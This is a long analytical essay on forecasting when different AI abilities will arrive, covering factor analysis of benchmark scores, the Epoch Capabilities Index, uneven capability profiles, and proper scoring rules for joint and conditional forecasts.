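The November forecast also differs from the 2016 survey on which jobs AI will be able to do first. When AI Impacts asked for dates, researchers gave an even chance that machines could replace truck drivers in ten years, shop assistants in 13.5, surgeons in 30 and AI researchers in 50. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will outdo AI researchers about 39 years before that median date, around the time the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it to be able to replace truck drivers.

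## Whether AI abilities rise together or separately

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry decades before AI could match the best student mathematicians. To do better, a forecaster would need to know how AI abilities are related. If one quantity governed them all, the forecaster would only need to predict that quantity and how much of it each task requires. If the abilities were unrelated, each would need its own forecast, and progress in mathematics would be no reason to expect progress in anything else.

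Researchers who give many models the same tests usually find that the scores rise and fall together. But the best models at any time are still far better at some things than at others.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that one underlying quantity, which he called general intelligence, explained the pattern, and developed factor analysis to look for it. Researchers now apply the same method to AI models' benchmark scores.

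Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. For every pair of columns, they calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They then look for a common factor, one underlying quantity that would produce those correlations. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings.

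Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 on the factor, software 0.8 and tidying 0.5. Mathematics and software should then have a correlation of 0.72, and mathematics and tidying 0.45. If the real correlation between mathematics and software is 0.9, the factor leaves 0.18 unexplained, and those two tests probably share something that tidying lacks. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor explains. That share is 81% for mathematics, 64% for software and 25% for tidying, or about 57% on average.

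Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, they compare the real table with random tables of the same size. They keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the matching factor in the random tables.

### The evidence for a common factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 language models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained at least 58% of the variation in each.

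Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, or about 80% and 75% of the time under the same assumption. A benchmark from a different category therefore predicted a model's ranking nearly as well as one from the same category.

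These correlations are the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical method, which "stitches" benchmarks together through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

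The method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a steepness *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 14 points more capable should score 89% if the slope *a* is 0.15, but only 67% if *a* is 0.05. As Epoch AI points out, models will probably saturate a steep benchmark quickly, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

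Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that November.

One number would be a poor summary if models had very different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The first component captured about half the variation in the index's data, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second component was only borderline significant, and the others were no larger than in random data.

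The history of language models also supports the view that AI abilities improve from a common cause. Developers trained early large models mainly to predict the next word of ordinary web text. The models then beat specialised programs at many language tasks without being trained for each one separately. If this continues, a forecaster can expect progress even on abilities that no company is working on.

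### What the correlations can't settle

Scores can correlate strongly just because the models differ in age. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher when the data are sparse and cover a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two abilities both improve by 14 points a year for unrelated reasons. Among models released on the same day, scores on each ability have a standard deviation of five points, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Across models released evenly over two years, the correlation would be 0.72, almost the same as Epoch's median, but across models released within six months it would be 0.14.

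The same caution applies to comparisons with people. The leading factor typically accounts for about half of the variation in human test scores, well below the 75% for the 156 models, but psychologists usually compare people of similar age. In a sample that ranged from toddlers to adults, the leading factor would account for much more of the variation, because adults would do better on everything.

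When progress on one ability slows, a forecaster should expect progress on a second to slow too if the two share a cause, but not if they are separate trends. Researchers could test which is true by comparing only models released at about the same time, or by checking whether a model with an unusually large gain on one benchmark also made unusually large gains on the others.

Filling in missing data may also strengthen the pattern. Most models have scores for only some of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores for its component analysis from the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more consistent than they are.

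The number of factors also depends on what researchers include. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. An analysis can't find a factor for abilities that none of its benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks Epoch lists as most heavily weighted involves a physical robot, so a model's place on the index is a poor guide to when robots will tidy rooms.

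Even a genuine common factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each ability requires separate work, but developers fund all of it because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

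In the second component, benchmarks that involve operating a computer or doing office work had positive weights, while some tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative ones. Four of the five highest-scoring models on this component were versions of Claude Sonnet, and the fifth was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This fits the contingent explanation, but the evidence is weak because the component is borderline.

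### Where profiles are uneven

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. But most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, so good results may be weak evidence of AI's ability to do research as a whole. In their own first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

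The rejections show that a gap exists, but Kapoor and colleagues would need results for open-ended work from at least two dates to show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has found a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results for tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

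The likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A program can check a proof or run software thousands of times a day, but it takes longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Games are also easy to check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate them.

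The distinction between checkable and open-ended work doesn't explain all the differences between AI abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Within this one job, the agents were much better at monitoring experiments than at some of the engineering, even though software is considered one of AI's strengths.

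AI agents did only moderately worse on longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an October success rate of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those of four to eight hours. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. An extrapolation from the Epoch index implies that in September 2026 the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. Real work is probably harder for AI than benchmarks, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much harder, because if a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate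 are impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect AI could not exceed 80% reliability at any task length. Naam considers this objection, among others.

Models with similar overall scores can also behave very differently. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer on questions it can't answer correctly.

| Model | Tested | Guessed when it lacked the right answer |
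|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |

On the Epoch index in October, Opus 5.5 was about three points ahead of Argon, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. But Opus 5.5 guessed more than twelve times as often when it lacked the answer. The index would be a bad guide for a hospital that needed a model to decline to answer in those cases.

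The table doesn't show what share of questions each model answers correctly. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gets 10% of all questions wrong. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gets about 7% wrong. The gap in wrong answers can therefore be much smaller than the gap in guessing rates. How often a model guesses also depends on what a company rewards in training, so this rate may not fall as models become more capable.

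The contrast between AI's scores in mathematics and software is more familiar. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score had been about 5% fourteen months earlier. In October, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI's changes to software by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this test, the best score in Anthropic's comparison.

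The scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and on FrontierCode 2.0 show that an AI can solve nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems while the best models still often write code that a maintainer would reject. They don't mean that AI is twice as good at mathematics as at software, because points on different tests aren't comparable. FrontierCode 2.0 was also only weeks old, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had looked far more difficult when it was new.

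### Moravec's observation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. His explanation was that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because they don't notice how much work their brains do, and engineers have to reproduce that work.

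Robots still fit this observation fairly well, since they were slow at folding clothes even when AI had matched the best Putnam entrants. Robotics companies also lack an equivalent of the web, which gave language models a vast supply of text, so they have to collect much of their data by operating machines or simulating them.

Language models show a milder version of the same weakness when they look at pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96–98% right at the first attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when the scoring required consistent success across families of four closely related questions.

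Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right if its errors are independent. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the test is aimed at weak spots. Their more useful finding is that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and that giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

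Moravec's observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines is only a tendency. Small children follow speech easily, and AI now transcribes it very well. A forecaster who assumed that AI would be late to gain every ability people find easy would have been wrong about speech transcription.

### Why the same trend can produce different dates

A strong common factor can underlie models' scores even when each model is better at some tasks than others. Correlations depend on whether the models that are better at one task are also better at another, not on how hard either task is. Two abilities can therefore have a correlation of 1 and still become useful years apart if one requires more capability than the other.

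In Epoch AI's data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a practice paper for a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Someone who needed a score of 75% could have used that model for the first kind of problem but not the second, even though both are mathematics.

If the index rises by *r* points a year, it will take *d*/*r* years to go from one threshold to another *d* points higher. At 14 points a year, it takes about 13 months to rise 15 points between thresholds. If the pace doubles, it takes about six and a half months.

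A doubling is realistic for at least one company. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The Rundown AI reports a measured figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole field sped up that much, the 13-month gap would shrink to about seven months, with a range of five to nine.

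But METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, and progress may not have sped up as much on abilities that depend on judgement. Suppose AI needs another 10 points to be useful at coding and another 25 to be useful at research judgement. The table shows how many months AI would take to reach each level.

| What doubles in pace | Coding | Judgement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 21 | 13 |
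| Both | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Only coding | 4 | 21 | 17 |

Faster progress shortens the time between the arrival of the two abilities if it applies to both, but lengthens it if it applies only to coding. A forecaster who knows only the average pace of AI progress therefore can't tell whether the gap will grow or shrink.

When an AI ability arrives can depend as much on the required reliability as on the type of task. Under the index's formula, raising the expected score from 50% to 99% takes 4.6/*a* points. If *a* is 0.15, that is about 31 points, or a little over two years at the usual pace. If *a* is 0.05, it is 92 points, or more than six years. An AI that suggests answers for a person to check could therefore arrive long before one that does the same task unsupervised.

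These calculations assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from the model's assumptions, as they do for IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as one from 85 to 100. The dates on which AI passed earlier thresholds are unaffected, since stretching the scale would move a threshold and the models' values together. Forecasts are affected, because progress that looks steady on one scale would speed up or slow down on another. The 13 months is therefore only an illustration of the size of the gap.

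The evidence on open-ended tasks may also reflect a threshold. Judgement may depend on the same underlying capability as coding but require more of it, rather than being a separate ability that current training barely improves. The threshold explanation is more likely if reviewers' marks for AI research papers rise steadily as models gain points on the index. Judgement is more likely to be a separate ability if the marks hardly move after models gain another 20 points.

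### Three causes of joint arrival

Abilities may arrive together because they share a training method, because they share inputs such as computing power, or because developers use one to build another. All three would produce positive correlations between benchmarks, so factor analysis can't distinguish them, even though they lead to different forecasts.

| Cause | What should arrive together | If progress on the cause stalls |
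|---|---|---|
| Shared training method | Abilities that the method suits | Those abilities slow, others may not |
| Shared inputs | Whatever companies choose to spend them on | Most abilities slow at about the same time |
| One ability builds another | The second follows the first after a delay | The second is late, the first is unaffected |

Abilities that share a training method may improve together. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, for example, should improve mathematics, programming and games at about the same time in every company that uses it, while judgement lags. Current models look much like this. If somebody found a reliable way to grade open-ended work automatically, several abilities that now lag could suddenly improve within one or two generations of models. A forecaster who had only extended each ability's trend separately would miss all of these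 improvements.

**Shared inputs.** Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Companies can use the same chips to train a model for law, medicine or software, so more chips allow progress in all three. Cheap processors similarly allowed progress on the computing forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, but not on the forecast of human hibernation.

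Inputs are also limited, so chips that a company uses to improve software are unavailable for robots. Abilities may therefore compete for inputs at any one time, even if growing budgets improve all of them over several years. Companies with similar budgets but different priorities should have different ability profiles, as Anthropic's models did in Epoch's second component. If investment fell, progress could slow across abilities that have no technical connection, a point Epoch makes about the contingent case, in which developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark.

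One AI ability can help build others. If AI that writes good software helps researchers develop better training methods, progress in coding will later speed up progress in other abilities. A long delay in coding would then delay those abilities too, but a delay in robotics would have little effect on coding.

There are signs that this has begun. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

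AI's help will reach some abilities sooner than others. An AI can write a robot's control program in minutes, but someone still has to build the robot and test it. Mathematics and software need no such physical trials, so they would probably benefit first, and their lead over physical work could grow for a while before it shrank.

The best evidence for this third cause is METR's judgement that AI's help explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could soon be improving itself with few obstacles. But METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A better test would compare research teams with the same computing power and training methods but different access to AI agents. If the teams with better agents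 made faster progress on abilities the agents lacked, that would be good evidence that one ability was helping to build another.

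## How to forecast and score several AI abilities jointly

Nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes, so a forecaster has to give probabilities for several abilities without knowing exactly what connects them. Most of the advice from studies of past forecasts is about forecasting one thing at a time.

### What the rival readings recommend

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser wrote that futurists judged feasibility well but dates badly. That suggests keeping their lists of feasible inventions and putting wide date ranges on them, as he recommends. He also recommends building quantitative models, even if the forecaster doesn't believe their results, because critics can then challenge and update one part at a time.

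People who think past forecasts were poor trust detailed knowledge of a subject and regular review of past mistakes. Karnofsky thinks forecasts are worth acting on even if they are no better than past ones, as long as forecasters claim less certainty. Muehlhauser's later article implies a stricter standard, in which forecasts are worded precisely, state probabilities, and are judged against a baseline with a proper scoring rule.

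A forecaster can follow nearly all of this advice at once, but the parts about shared causes conflict. On the harsh reading, many forecasts failed because people applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Someone who expects AI progress in mathematics, software and robotics to speed up together because AI as a whole is speeding up is doing the same thing. The harsh reading implies that a specialist should forecast each ability, but the separate forecasts would not show whether the abilities arrive together. A reasonable compromise is to give the big idea a probability, then ask each specialist for one forecast assuming it is true and another assuming it is false.

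People also disagree about what forecasts are for. RAND, which ran the 1964 survey, now advises planners to use them mainly to structure scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. That works for a handful of scenarios, but with a thousand combinations of abilities, planners need at least rough probabilities to decide which to ignore.

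### Multiplying the 2022 probabilities

The 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the assumed link between abilities can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to each of four AI results that later happened, but no probability that all four would happen.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
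| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *All four, if independent* | *0.003%* | *0.2%* |
| *All four, if linked as closely as possible* | *2.3%* | *8.6%* |

Multiplying the four probabilities, which assumes the results are independent, gives about 0.00003 for the superforecasters (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and about 0.002 for the experts. With full dependence, the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold.

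Under full dependence, the combination is about 740 times as likely as under independence using the superforecasters' probabilities, and about 43 times as likely using the experts'. The assumption about dependence matters more than the choice of group. Although the experts gave every result a higher probability, the combination is more than ten times as likely using the superforecasters' figures with full dependence as it is using the experts' figures with independence.

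Neither extreme is plausible, because language models produced all four results but the tests differ in difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters had put a 10% chance on very fast progress in language models and, given such progress, chances of 75%, 60%, 90% and 20% on the four results. With suitably low chances without such progress, these numbers fit all four of their published figures. The chance of all four results is then about 0.8%, or one in 120.

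These are group figures, so they aren't any one person's joint forecast, and combining people's forecasts can make results look linked even when every forecaster thinks they are independent. For example, suppose ten forecasters all think four results are independent, but one gives each result a 90% chance and the other nine give each 1%. The group's average for each result is 9.9%, and multiplying those averages gives a 0.01% chance of all four. If each forecaster instead works out the chance of all four first, the average of their answers is 6.6%, nearly all of it from the forecaster who said 90%. Tournament organizers who want a joint forecast therefore have to ask each participant for one before combining the answers.

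### Three abilities in a fast or slow world

Suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of three abilities has an 80% chance of arriving by a given date if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. In either case, the abilities arrive independently of one another.

Each ability has a 50% chance overall, because half of 80% plus half of 20% is 50%. The chance that all three arrive is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³, which is 0.256 + 0.004, or 26%. A forecaster who multiplies the separate probabilities gets 0.5³, or 12.5%.

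| Abilities that arrive | Fast or slow world | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| Exactly two | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Exactly one | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.26 | 0.125 |

The probability of a mixed outcome, where some abilities arrive and others don't, falls from 0.75 to 0.48. That is still nearly half, even with a strong common cause, so it would also be a mistake to plan only for all of the abilities arriving or none of them.

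The two forecasters also revise their forecasts differently as they learn which abilities have arrived. If the first ability arrives by the date, the forecaster who believes in fast and slow worlds raises the chance of the second from 50% to 68%. If the second arrives as well, that forecaster raises the chance of the third to about 76%. If the first ability does not arrive by the date, the same forecaster lowers the chance of the second to 32%. The forecaster who assumes independence stays at 50% throughout.

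The gap between the forecasters grows with the number of abilities. With ten abilities instead of three, the chance that all of them arrive is about 5.4% in the model and 0.1% under independence.

### Scoring the whole combination

Scoring each ability separately with the Brier score can't distinguish these two forecasters, since both gave every ability a 50% chance. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) explains more generally that scores for separate quantities can't show how the quantities are related.

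The logarithmic rule can score a joint forecast of several abilities. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) credits the rule to a 1952 paper by Good. For events that either happen or don't, the score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the exact combination that occurred. Like the Brier score, it is proper, and lower is better.

| Outcome | Fast or slow world | Independent |
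|---|---|---|
| All three arrive | −ln(0.26) = 1.35 | −ln(0.125) = 2.08 |
| Only mathematics arrives | −ln(0.08) = 2.53 | −ln(0.125) = 2.08 |

The 0.08 is a third of the 0.24 for "exactly one", because any of the three abilities could be the one that arrives. The forecaster who expected a link gains 0.73 when all three arrive and loses 0.45 when only one does. That forecaster scores better overall, across many such groups of abilities, if "all" and "none" together make up more than about 38% of outcomes.

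An auditor can also divide the score into two parts. The separate 50% forecasts contribute 2.08 in every case. The rest, −0.73 or +0.45, comes from what the forecaster said about the link between the abilities. Ziel and Berk similarly use one score for separate forecasts of continuous quantities and another for the dependence between those quantities. The auditor should still rank forecasters on the total, because someone could improve the second part by deliberately misstating the separate probabilities.

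Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a combination zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, so forecasters should use zero only for combinations that are logically impossible.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, warn that no single score captures everything and recommend using several. The variogram score, which they review, is well suited to arrival dates. In its simplest form, it compares the expected gap between each pair of abilities' arrival dates with the actual gap, and squares the difference. Moving every forecast date by the same number of years leaves the score unchanged. This helps separate errors about when abilities arrive from errors about which ones arrive together, though weather forecasters may regard it as a defect.

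### A form that an auditor can score

The old forecasts were hard to audit mostly because they omitted details that the form below would supply. The example, about laundry, uses invented figures.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What people will be able to do, with no device named | Have a household's washing folded without doing any of it |
| Form | The expected device and route, with a probability | A two-armed robot in the home: 70% |
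| Threshold | Measure, version, reliability, cost and judge | 95 of 100 mixed loads, at a shop worker's speed and wage, timed by a named laboratory |
| Date range | Years by which arrival has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 2028, 2032, 2045 |
| Link | Chance by a fixed date, with and without another ability | By the end of 2030: 35% if AI can maintain large software projects by then, 20% if not |
| Order and gap | Which ability comes first, and by how much | Software first: 90%. Expected gap: five years |
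| Baseline | The answer from extending a trend | 2034, from yearly gains in folding speed |

The threshold will probably take the most work. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, notes that a benchmark score depends on the test's version, the instructions, the computing budget and the judge as well as on the model. Across seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test, he found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old version would see roughly a twelvefold rise on the new one and appear too cautious. The 1.2 figure is rough (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so the form should also specify how to convert scores if the test changes.

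Some thresholds are hard to treat this way. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can make almost any vague statement scorable by appointing someone to judge it later, though this is often too expensive.

The baseline has a similar problem. In 2014, Muehlhauser advised extrapolating from inputs to innovation, not just from the calendar. For AI, the obvious input is computing power, but only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Trends have done well in past audits, so a calendar trend is still a useful baseline where the input data are missing. To test the forecaster's view of how the abilities are linked, the auditor can multiply the baseline's separate probabilities and score the product as a competing joint forecast.

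The entries also have to agree with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives examples of linked questions that expose contradictions, such as asking for the chance of one event, of another and of both, or for the chance of one event given that another does or doesn't happen. In the laundry example, suppose the forecaster gives the software ability an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The chance for laundry must then be 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 20%, or 32%, which is compatible with the date range. A forecaster who wrote 45% would contradict the link entry, because a weighted average of 35% and 20% can't exceed 35%.

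The same entries give the full joint forecast for 2030: 28% for both abilities, 52% for software alone, 4% for laundry alone and 16% for neither. The auditor can score it with the logarithmic rule as soon as 2030 ends. Using a fixed date lets the auditor count abilities that haven't arrived, which Mullins's average date errors left out.

To see how the different errors would appear, suppose someone forecast three abilities for 2028, 2030 and 2034.

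| What happened | Average date error | Average error in gaps | Order | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032, 2034 and 2038 | 4 years late | 0 | Right | Right |
| 2028, 2030 and 2034, on other devices | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 2026, 2030 and 2036 | 0 | 2.7 years | Right | Right |
| 2034, 2032 and 2028 | 0.7 years late | 0 | Wrong | Right |

The first row shows only a timing error, and moving every date by four years would correct it. The second row shows a configuration error. If the forecaster had given the expected device a 70% probability, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 each time, while the forecasts about function would still score well.

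In the third row, the abilities arrived further apart than forecast. The average date is still exactly right because the early and late errors cancel, so it hides this bundling error. The last row shows a weakness of the variogram score, which uses the size of each gap but ignores its direction. All three gaps are the right size even though the order is exactly backwards, so the form needs a separate entry for order. For example, the 2016 survey put laundry-folding robots 28 years ahead of the Putnam milestone. If robots reached the laundry standard 28 years after that milestone, in 2053, the gap would still score as exactly right.

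### Joint and conditional forecasts published so far

The closest thing to a published joint forecast of AI abilities is the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, each covering research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

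| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

They also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s overall and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. With this design, the researchers found that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. They also checked for contradictions, for example between the conditional and unconditional forecasts, and invited participants to revise their answers.

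But the survey assumes most of what it would need to find out about which abilities arrive together. Five areas with three levels each make 243 possible combinations, and the scenarios describe three of them. A participant who expected rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics had to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall. The instructions acknowledged that progress might be uneven, but we can't tell from the published probabilities how uneven participants expected it to be. Asking them to choose a level for each area would have added only five questions.

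The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used similar scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that even the slow scenario described something close to human-level general AI. A co-author of the panel's report replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree that much about the present may give the same probability but mean different things by it, which is a good reason to insist on thresholds.

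Other published forecasts link AI progress to its consequences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow through 2030 and $70 billion if it was rapid. The same experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. These forecasts would help someone prepare for rapid AI progress, but they don't show which abilities would cause the damage.

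In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for simplified networks of linked questions about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then invited the public to forecast whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, together with the four most informative earlier indicators. Forecasters could say how each indicator would change the chance of that outcome. However, the question pairs omit all six links among the four indicators.

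Many ordinary forecasts are conditional too. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that no one deliberately and substantially slows AI development. If someone does, an auditor should treat the forecast as void. The group would need a second forecast for the slowdown case to get a score whether or not a slowdown happens.

### Objections to joint forecasting

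Few people would carefully fill in a survey that asked for the probability of each of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten abilities. The panel author who answered the critic defended the use of three scenarios by saying that more would burden participants and lower the quality of their answers.

Forecasters can avoid most of this work by describing a shared cause instead of listing combinations. For example, they can consider one world where AI progress is fast and another where it is slow. Ten abilities then need 21 numbers: the chance of the fast world, and each ability's chance in each world. If the abilities are independent within each world, these numbers determine the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations. A forecaster who thinks faster software progress won't help robots much can give them nearly the same chance in both worlds. Someone who disagrees can keep the structure and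 change the numbers, which *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends as a way to compare people's views.

AI may also take over the tedious work of forecasting many branches. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting 2¹⁰ branches would be crazy to ask of people but might only mean a somewhat larger bill for an AI. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September.

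A more serious difficulty is that, according to Sarma and colleagues, the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether its probabilities are reliable. Checking joint forecasts requires more of them than checking single ones. Even if the model of fast and slow worlds were exactly right, a forecaster using it would need about 30 separate groups of three abilities to have a better than 90% chance of outscoring someone who assumed the abilities were independent.

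Those groups would also have to come from different periods, because the results of one fast decade would look the same as those of unrelated abilities that each had an 80% chance of arriving all along. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress is ambiguous for the same reason. Progress may have been unusually fast, or the forecasters may share a bias.

Shorter-range forecasts help somewhat, because if forecasters fill in the form every year, an auditor can check whether an unexpectedly good year for one ability also tends to be a good year for others. More questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, but its organisers would have to re-examine the individual answers to learn anything about joint beliefs.

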